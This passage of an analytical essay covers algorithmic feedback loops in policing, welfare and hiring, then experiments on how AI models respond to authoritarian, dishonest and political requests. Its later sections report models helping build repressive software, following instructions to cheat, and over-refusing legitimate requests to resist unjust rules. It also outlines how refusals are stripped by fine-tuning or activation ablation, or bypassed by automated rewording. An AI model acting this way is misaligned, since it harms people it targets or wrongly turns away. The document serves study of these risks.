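where s is A's true share of crime, R is the weight of the reports from both districts, and D is the weighted difference between what patrols find in B and in A. If crime rates are 10% and 20% and the station gives reports and discoveries equal weight, this becomes x² − 4x + 1 = 0. A then gets 27% of the patrols, although it has 33% of the crime.

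| Crime found per visit (A, B) | B's share of crime | B's patrols, using discoveries only | B's patrols, using reports as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 50% | Depends on early chance | 50% |
| 10%, 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10%, 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

Residents' reports stop the runaway growth but leave some of the distortion, at least if people in both districts are equally likely to call the police.

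Ensign and colleagues also found a way to remove the drift. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other district. Suppose she makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and finds a crime on a tenth of them, which gives 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. She records about a tenth of A's crimes and nine-tenths of B's, or nine from each. Her records now show equal crime in the two districts, though she has discarded most of her data. The correction assumes that she searches equally hard in both districts. If she arrests people in A for things she ignores in B, the filtered data are still biased.

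### Oakland

The urn model built on a simulation in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and Isaac gave Oakland's police records of drug crimes to PredPol, a program that adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict which small areas will have crime the next day. They compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from a national health survey.

Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. PredPol would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. As these extra crimes entered the data, PredPol's predictions increasingly concentrated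 on the places it had already picked.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare Oakland's most heavily policed area with one chosen at random. The heavily policed area had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. When their urn simulation used only crimes that police discovered, that area ended up with every patrol. With the correction, its share of patrols settled near 61%, its share of the two areas' estimated drug use.

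These results depend on survey estimates of who uses drugs and where, but the loop does not. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that even perfectly representative crime data would become unrepresentative once the program started directing patrols. The 20% figure was an assumption, though, as was the idea that police would follow the program's advice.

### Real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no sign that predictive policing added racial bias to arrests. For several months in each of three police divisions, officers received a daily map of twenty places to patrol, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The racial mix of arrests was about the same on algorithm days as on analyst days. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's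 target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

PredPol's founders were behind this study, but a bigger limitation is that it hardly tested the feedback loop. The program used reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend less on where police patrol than drug arrests do. The two kinds of day also alternated in the same divisions, so a crime that police found on one day could influence either map later. The analysts may also have been biased.

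The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million crime predictions that PredPol software made for 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all, while most Black residents lived in such areas in only four places. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in a predicted area were no more common on days with a prediction than on other days. Officers may have ignored the software, in which case its predictions did not reinforce themselves. Nearly every department refused to release records of how its officers had responded to the predictions.

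The most informative field evidence comes from one large American jurisdiction that changed the settings of PredPol, its crime-prediction software, in November 2019. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared boxes on the map that the software had flagged to officers with similar boxes that it still flagged after the change but no longer showed them. Police presence reduced serious crime by about three incidents per thousand flagged boxes, and weaker evidence suggests it increased recorded traffic offences.

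So the loop can run in either direction. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the data and the program sends police elsewhere. If patrols record traffic or drug offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the program sends police back. A police department can therefore weaken the loop by leaving such offences out of the data. That wouldn't solve everything. Jabri also found that police presence widened racial gaps in arrests, even for serious violent crime, where arrests of white people fell.

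*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) also shows that results depend heavily on the data. It tested several methods on Baltimore's records over 300 simulated days. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate than older ways of mapping crime, but its patrols became less evenly distributed between neighbourhoods in every scenario. They drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. The racial bias rose and fell as crime moved around the city, instead of growing steadily as in the urn model.

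Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but predictive policing is still in use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the concerns about predictive policing and cites a knife crime model at West Midlands Police in England as an example of a deployed system.

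### Mistakes that nobody can see

In hiring and lending, an organisation learns only how the people it accepts turn out. Suppose a bank lends to people from a certain town only if it expects at least 90% of them to repay. It has made ten loans there, and by bad luck two borrowers failed to repay, so its model predicts a repayment rate of 80%. The true rate is 95%. The bank stops lending there, gets no new data, and keeps the wrong estimate. If its estimate had been too high, it would have made more loans, lost money and corrected the error. An organisation therefore tends to notice when it has overestimated people, but can go on underestimating them indefinitely. Banks could detect these underestimates by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, but that costs money.

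Timnit Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes a similar loop in hiring. A company that has mostly hired one kind of person trains its screening tool on those employees, the tool picks more people like them, and the next version is trained on an even narrower workforce. Amazon built a tool that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges or clubs, but abandoned it after its engineers noticed.

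In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues compare the growth of bias to compound interest. If every new generation of models is 10% more biased than the last, bias doubles in a little over seven generations. They also argue that biases in different systems could reinforce one another, since poor medical treatment makes it harder to get a good education or job. But they don't measure how fast bias grows across real generations of models, and acknowledge that institutions can repair or replace a biased model once they notice the problem, though this often takes several years.

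### When everyone uses the same model

A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, but this helps less if all the employers use the same software. Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of equally qualified applicants. If they decide independently, about 6 applicants in 1,000 are rejected by all ten, because 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006. If all ten rely on one model that gives each applicant the same result every time, 600 in 1,000 are rejected by all ten. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would not reveal the difference.

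The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer may not wrong anybody, but that systematic exclusion from a large part of the job market wrongs the people excluded. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that shared software can also hurt employers, who may make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

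Different companies' models can also fail the same people. A 2023 study led by Connor Toups examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that every available system failed on some of the same cases. Improvements to one company's system rarely fixed those shared failures.

The most important legal test so far is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. It denies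 that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The court hasn't established that a shared model caused Mobley's rejections, but it would be hard for him to find out without suing.

Being rejected everywhere can also produce the evidence that leads to further rejection. If every employer turns someone away for a year, she has a year-long gap in her work history, and the next hiring model may score her lower because of it.

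### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay childcare benefits because of small errors. Some had to return everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because a form lacked a signature or they had paid slightly too little of the childcare cost themselves. Officials often refused repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, and families lost homes and jobs.

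From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Staff weren't told why an application had scored highly. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a discriminatory loop in which the model picked out more non-citizens and learned from the results, but it doesn't measure how much the scores shifted over time. The harsh repayment rules and the hunt for fraud predated the model, which made an already bad policy more discriminatory.

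Outsiders slowly stopped it. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents kept pursuing the case. The authority stopped using nationality in the model in 2018. Prime minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and he won the election two months later. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each and had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims by 2025.

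### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, it often treated people as having earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system applied that average to every fortnight, including those when she had reported earning nothing, and sent her a bill. She then had to prove the bill was wrong, perhaps with payslips from a company that no longer existed. If she didn't answer, the agency treated the debt as real.

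The agency had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. At its peak, Robodebt sent about that many letters a week. It unlawfully claimed around A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, some of whom killed themselves, according to their families.

Robodebt produced evidence that seemed to support it, even though it didn't learn from its results and so didn't become more biased with each round. A person who gave up and paid looked like a person who had owed the money. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, which made the scheme harder to abandon. Members of an appeals tribunal had ruled against such debts since 2017, but the agency didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have set a precedent. It stopped using income averaging only in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission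 reported in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Robodebt shows that a simple rule can do harm on a huge scale if it is easy to apply and hard to challenge. Australia hasn't entirely solved this problem. In August 2025 its ombudsman found that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider each person's circumstances, but nobody had updated the system.

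### Old groups or new ones?

Most of these cases deepen inequalities that already existed. The Dutch model gave non-citizens higher risk scores, and Robodebt mostly billed poor people. Lending models can have the same effect through indirect measures. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Such a model can mark down an applicant because of other people's defaults, even if she has never missed a payment.

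But a score can also turn people into a group. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, because an algorithm had put him on a "heat list" of about 400 people likely to be involved in violence. McDaniel later told *The Verge* that neighbours took him for an informer after police visits, and that he was shot twice as a result. If he is right, being on the list helped cause the violence it predicted. The list also deepened an existing racial division, since 85% of the people with the highest scores in a later version were Black men, according to a newspaper investigation cited by The Markup.

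Automated decisions might also disadvantage groups that have no earlier equivalent. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter points out that models can sort people by whether they own a dog or which web browser they use, and discrimination law protects neither group. In a 2025 study of simulated hiring, Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that language models favored applications they had generated. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Employers could presumably correct this bias, and it falls far short of creating a caste. Experiments also suggest that people who work with a biased system absorb some of its bias, which could help a new ranking of groups persist after the software is no longer used.

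People ranked by a score have trouble resisting it because they usually don't know who else has the same score. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, a company that they say secretly rates candidates from zero to five. They want the right to see the reports about them and correct errors, as Americans can with their credit records. The Dutch parents had mostly faced the tax authority alone until they found one another through lawyers and journalists and acted together.

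### Does talk of superintelligence distract from this?

Some critics think warnings about future AI draw attention away from people AI already harms. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew partly out of eugenics, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and centralise power. They prefer narrow systems that engineers can test for a definite purpose.

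O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. If they alone understand the danger, they can present themselves as indispensable and ask for money and freedom from oversight. Meanwhile, software directs the movements of warehouse workers, and poorly paid moderators watch videos of child abuse to train AI filters. He complains that a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, although many of the systems now harming people are small. Robodebt would have been far too small for those duties to apply.

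O'Sullivan is right that executives benefit from being seen as humanity's guardians. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the people who give it, and many who worry about future AI don't build it. There is also some evidence against the claim about attention. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about it without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. These experiments don't settle the matter, because O'Sullivan is also concerned about research funding and laws, where money or time spent on one problem may be unavailable for another.

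Others reply that present and future harms are stages of the same process. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms from AI could accumulate until a society can no longer absorb a shock. Bohdal and colleagues think unfair AI could add to the strain of climate change and contribute to serious unrest. A more capable system could also make decisions that no simple rule can handle, such as how well someone interviewed or whether a parent is fit to keep a child, and replace more of the staff who might have noticed a mistake.

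Greater capability might also reduce errors, so the reach of these systems seems more certain to grow than their bias. That makes appeals more important. A right to review by a human official who can overturn the decision would have helped the Dutch parents, and it would also keep the government dependent on officials who can refuse an order. O'Sullivan's proposals, such as audits by workers and citizens' assemblies with power over predictive policing, would limit both current employers and more powerful future ones. The two sides will still disagree about whether a regulator with a small staff should inspect a benefits office or an AI laboratory.

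## Experiments on AI models and the people who use them

Soldiers and officials can refuse a ruler's orders. Replacing them with AI would remove that obstacle only if the AI systems didn't refuse too. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models would refuse by sending them the kinds of request a dictator might make. Other experiments test what people are willing to ask AI to do, and how working with it changes their judgement.

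### Requests a dictator might make

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers. Some involved requests to help governments with mass surveillance, disinformation or the persecution of dissidents. Others involved companies that wanted to hide safety problems from inspectors or target their critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to one disguised as a routine programming job. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

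Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request emerged over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied.

On the programming jobs, by contrast, all five models complied almost every time, although the code made its purpose fairly obvious. For example, GPT-5.4 repaired a social credit database, and Opus 4.6 extended a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. Opus occasionally raised a concern, and in one case it refused to improve a program for targeting dissidents.

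This is the most worrying result, because a government building a repressive system would split much of the work into small technical jobs anyway. But human programmers also fix bugs without asking what the software is for, and Hall didn't test any. His experiment shows that models are poor at noticing what they are helping to build, but it doesn't show whether they are worse at this than the people they might replace.

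Hall is unsure how often models should refuse. A request to streamline content moderation could come from a censor or from an ordinary civil servant, and the model often can't tell which. If it refuses both, it becomes useless for much legitimate government work, and a private company decides what officials may do. The Defense Department made a similar objection to Anthropic's limits.

Surveillance requests can also sound like ordinary engineering. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026, working with Nicholas Vincent) tested ChatGPT's public website with 110 requests in seven categories between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. It helped with six of the seven about surveillance infrastructure, but only four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship. The other 55 requests used tricks such as a fictional setting or a false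 claim of authority, and ChatGPT helped with 40 of them. In 35 of those 40 answers, it neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

These results may differ from Hall's because his blunt requests, all of which GPT-5.4 resisted, usually made the authoritarian purpose plain, while some of Hussain's could have come from a city planner or a transport company. The website also didn't disclose which version of the model was answering. Hussain chose the requests to show the range of answers ChatGPT could give, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance in general.

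An AI supplier can still cut off users after its model has helped them. Hussain cites a February 2025 case in which OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media. OpenAI could see what these users were doing because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have monitored the use of an open-weight model running on a ministry's machines.

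### Whom a refusal protects

A model that refuses to help a ruler may also refuse to help the people under him. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this by sending 1,290 invented requests for help evading rules to 18 configurations of models from seven families. The rules came from governments, employers, landlords, schools and families, among others, and most were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose them.

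The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade bad rules, counting answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but didn't give the help requested. They declined about 96% of the time when the rule was fair, so they did make some distinction. Many requests involved information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. Even with those requests excluded, the models declined 60% of the time. They often discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed and then declined anyway.

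This caution has some justification. The model gets only one side of the story, and a tenant who describes a landlord's rule as discriminatory may be leaving something out. Pattison and colleagues used only cases in which the injustice would be obvious if the story were true, but a model can't check whether it is. Still, suggesting a lawyer doesn't much help someone whose government controls the courts.

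GPT-5.4, which had resisted all of Hall's blunt requests, helped with only about 10% of the requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4, which had helped Hall's would-be dictators much more readily, helped with 58% of those requests, but also with a third of the requests to evade fair rules. Neither model was good at distinguishing a ruler from someone resisting him. Pattison and colleagues thought Claude and Gemini did best, but no model helped people evade most of the bad rules while rarely helping them evade fair ones.

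#### The same petition in two countries

Some refusals by AI models follow the political concerns of a particular state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of ten models. In one test, each model received 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy. The requests came in groups of three that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One request in each group was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place.

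| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models developed in China | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four models developed in the United States | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

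The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to criticise a government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support alone. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that blocking criticism makes it even harder for a ruler to get honest information.

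It isn't clear why the models behave this way. Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, but training data or a developer's general caution could also play a part. The American models also treated China differently, though the difference was much smaller.

Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence when they simply compared Chinese models with American ones. They adapted 96 requests from Hall's test, twelve in each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, surveillance, suppression of opposition, personality cults, democratic erosion and ethnic persecution. Translators put the requests into Chinese and French, and the researchers matched 58 of them with non-political requests of similar severity. In English, the gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political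 requests than for the matched ones. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

A user who gets an outright refusal at least knows that something is off limits. When Liu and colleagues repeated the citizens' requests in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without saying so, compared with 2% in English. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps in how 14 models from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere described 2,371 political figures. They counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that most other models mentioned. Refusals and omissions mostly matched what was sensitive for audiences in the developer's own country. Those models date from 2024, but omissions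 are just as hard for readers to notice now.

Censorship can also affect people outside the country that imposes it. Meta's Oversight Board, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), asked ten commercial models to write politically critical material, such as flyers and poems, about ten countries. In a companion article, *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% of requests about the five that don't. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where none of those countries' laws applied.

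Refusal probably restrains ordinary people more than it restrains rulers, because a government has the resources to search for wording that works or switch to another model, while a citizen who wants help with a petition may give up after the first refusal. In a separate and still preliminary test, Liu and colleagues used an automated program to reword authoritarian requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and it got 74.5% of them through.

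### Handing over the dishonest part

A human subordinate can make wrongdoing harder because the boss has to ask for it and the subordinate has to agree. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested both obstacles in experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025.

In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more if they reported a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules, such as "if I roll a three, report a three", about three-quarters were honest. Some participants instead set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling or describing it, and no more than 16% of them chose full honesty.

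The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave these to human agents and to models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked the human agents. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the human agents complied roughly 25 to 40% of the time, and the models roughly 60 to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than a general reminder about ethics did. Such a ban helps an honest employer whose staff might be tempted to cheat, but an employer who wanted the cheating would leave it out.

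The difference could matter a great deal for a scheme that needs many accomplices. If a fraud needs ten people, each with an independent 40% chance of going along, all ten will agree only about once in 10,000 attempts. Ten copies of one model aren't independent, so if the model is willing, it can do all ten jobs.

In real life, people can choose their accomplices, pay them and threaten them. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of the volunteers obeyed a scientist who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. An online game in which people can cheat for a few dollars can't show how often officials would obey a president. Newer models may also comply less often, as GPT-5.4 did with Hall's blunt requests.

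### A bias that doubled in one round

Deployed systems can reinforce their own mistakes when their decisions shape later data. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot created a similar feedback loop that included people, in experiments with 1,401 participants published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024.

Glickman and Sharot asked fifty people to judge whether groups of twelve faces were more happy or more sad on average. The groups were balanced overall, but people answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The bias grew partly because a network learns to give the most likely answer. If people call an ambiguous group sad 53% of the time, the network's best guess is "sad" every time.

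New participants then did the task and saw the network's answers. They had answered "more sad" about half the time before this, and did so about 56% of the time while working with the network. The bias was about 3 points in the first group of people, 15 in the network and 6 in the second group, so it roughly doubled in one full round. Other people's answers had a much weaker effect.

Few studies have measured anything like the gain of a loop involving AI, and in this one it was above 1. But Glickman and Sharot measured only one round, because they didn't train a second network on the second group's answers. The bias would also have to level off eventually, since the share of "more sad" answers can't exceed 100%. The loop can also be useful, as participants who worked with an accurate AI on another task became more accurate in their own judgements.

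Another of their experiments, closer to questions of rank, used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in about 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After people had seen some of these pictures, the share who picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager rose from about 32% to 38%. The software passed an old stereotype back to people in a stronger form. The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasted or whether it would change whom anyone hired.

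### Arguing better than experts

AI could also help a ruler by persuading people, so that he has less need to force them. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in a preprint that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters. In a test with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

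A larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, helps explain what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but more of those claims were false. Some of the change in people's opinions lasted at least a month.

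These experiments are strong evidence that AI can influence people. But the participants had agreed to talk to a model, and usually heard only one side. In an election, several parties would have persuasive models, and many voters would ignore all of these models. Persuasive AI would most help a government that controlled which models people could use, or a company whose assistant they already trusted.

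### Ten lives for one

An AI system may also have a ranking of people built into it that nobody chose. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to make many choices between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. They then gave each outcome a number, called its utility, that would predict the choices. In the formula they used, the chance that a model chooses outcome A over outcome B is

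P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If A's average is higher by the value of the square root, the model chooses A 84% of the time.

The researchers also varied the number of people in each outcome to work out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models chose more consistently, and rewording or translating the questions made little difference, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems of their own.

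Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, showed that these values depend on the task the model is given. They gave five models similar choices, either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of different kinds of outcome stayed roughly the same, but the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

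Exchange rates are fragile partly because the way researchers calculate them turns modest changes in a model's choices into large changes in the rate. Suppose the utility of saving N people is 0.5 × ln N in one country and 1 + 0.5 × ln N in another, and the square root in the formula is 1. If one person from each country is in danger, the model saves the person from the second country 84% of the time, and the implied exchange rate is e², or about 7.4 lives in the first country for one in the second. If the utility gap between the countries widens from 1 to 1.45, the model saves that person 93% of the time, and the exchange rate rises to about 18, roughly 2.5 times as high.

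So the ten-to-one figure shouldn't be taken literally. A shift of the typical size would change it to about four to one or twenty-five to one, though some shifts are larger and the two studies tested different models. Unequal treatment could persist in a different context even if the ratio changed. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* now uses a similar method to measure how newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, rank people, companies and countries. Its questions come without any surrounding task, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest the rankings could differ in other contexts.

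No ministry is known to let a chatbot decide whose life to save. The danger would be greater if hidden preferences about whose life to save affected how a model sorted asylum claims or allocated emergency aid, where officials might see only the final list. Testing the actual system on realistic cases would detect such preferences more easily than asking a general model how many American lives it would trade for other lives.

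#### Machines that prefer machine writing

Walter Laurito and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, tested whether AI models favor text written by models, a preference that might create a new kind of outsider. They gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. For products, GPT-4 chose its own description 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% for GPT-4 and 61% for human judges) and films (70% and 58%).

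This matches the preference that models showed in simulated hiring. If models also screen grant proposals and sales offers, people who can't afford a good model, or refuse to use one, would face a new disadvantage. But there were only 13 human judges, the models are now old, and a machine-written description may sometimes be better. Most people could also avoid the disadvantage by buying a cheap subscription.

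### Tests that age and refusals that can be removed

A small change in wording can completely change a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed less likely than newer models to sacrifice one person to save several. With a reworded question, GPT-4o chose the sacrifice 99 to 100% of the time, as the newer models did. A single set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about a model's character. Hall used many scenarios and several kinds of disguise, so the broad pattern he found is more convincing than any one answer.

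A conversation with a chatbot also differs greatly from work inside an institution. A soldier who receives an illegal order may know that his friends have received it too, or read about it in the news. He can warn others, and asking him to join a plot is dangerous because he may report it. A user can usually ask a model again after it refuses. If it refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of getting an answer. In this respect, a model that usually refuses is a much weaker safeguard than a person who usually refuses, unless someone monitors the attempts.

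The results also date quickly. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. That is a practical success, but training on the test makes it less informative because a model may learn to recognise its scenarios, so Hall wants to keep new ones secret. A blog post, Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, says that in a later round with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests while Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Those figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, models still differ widely.

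The owner of a model can also remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. The next year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, which they could switch off. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but they can still remove them from their own models because they control the training.

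An owner may not need to retrain a model to change what it says. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions. The change was clumsy, and users noticed it within hours. A careful change that affected only some people's answers, or only a government's private copy, would be much harder to catch.

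This is the main limit on refusal as a safeguard. A model's refusal can stop a low-level official or an ordinary customer, who cannot change the model. But Hall accepts that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's own limits. He therefore wants "constitutions for AI" that restrain those people from outside the model. For example, a rule might require several people to approve any change to a model that the army uses, and let an outside inspector compare the approved version with the one in service. The safeguard would then depend on people refusing again, but there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in an army.

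## Is control of AI concentrating or spreading?

If only one company had capable AI, a handful of people would decide who could use it and for what, but if thousands of organisations had it, nobody could keep it from a dictator. The measurements so far are mixed. A few companies hold most of the money and computing hardware, but rivals usually match any particular model within months.

### The money

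Anthropic, a leading AI developer, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Anthropic reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. More than half of the 500 largest American companies each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September.

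Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) describes the sale as the largest stock market debut on record. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately. It had spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Few organisations could raise enough money to compete at that scale.

Fast growth doesn't prove concentration, though, because power depends on each company's share of the total. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $71 billion a year at the end of September. That month Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. If both figures are right and the companies count revenue in similar ways, Anthropic, founded in 2021, had caught up with the early leader. This looks more like competition among a few very rich companies than one company pulling far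 ahead.

The companies that own data centres spend even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. They and the chipmakers have also put more than $100 billion into AI laboratories and young cloud companies, which use the money to rent or buy computing power from their investors. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, called this "circular financing" in a speech in Milan, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients, so a laboratory that appears independent may depend on one of its investors.

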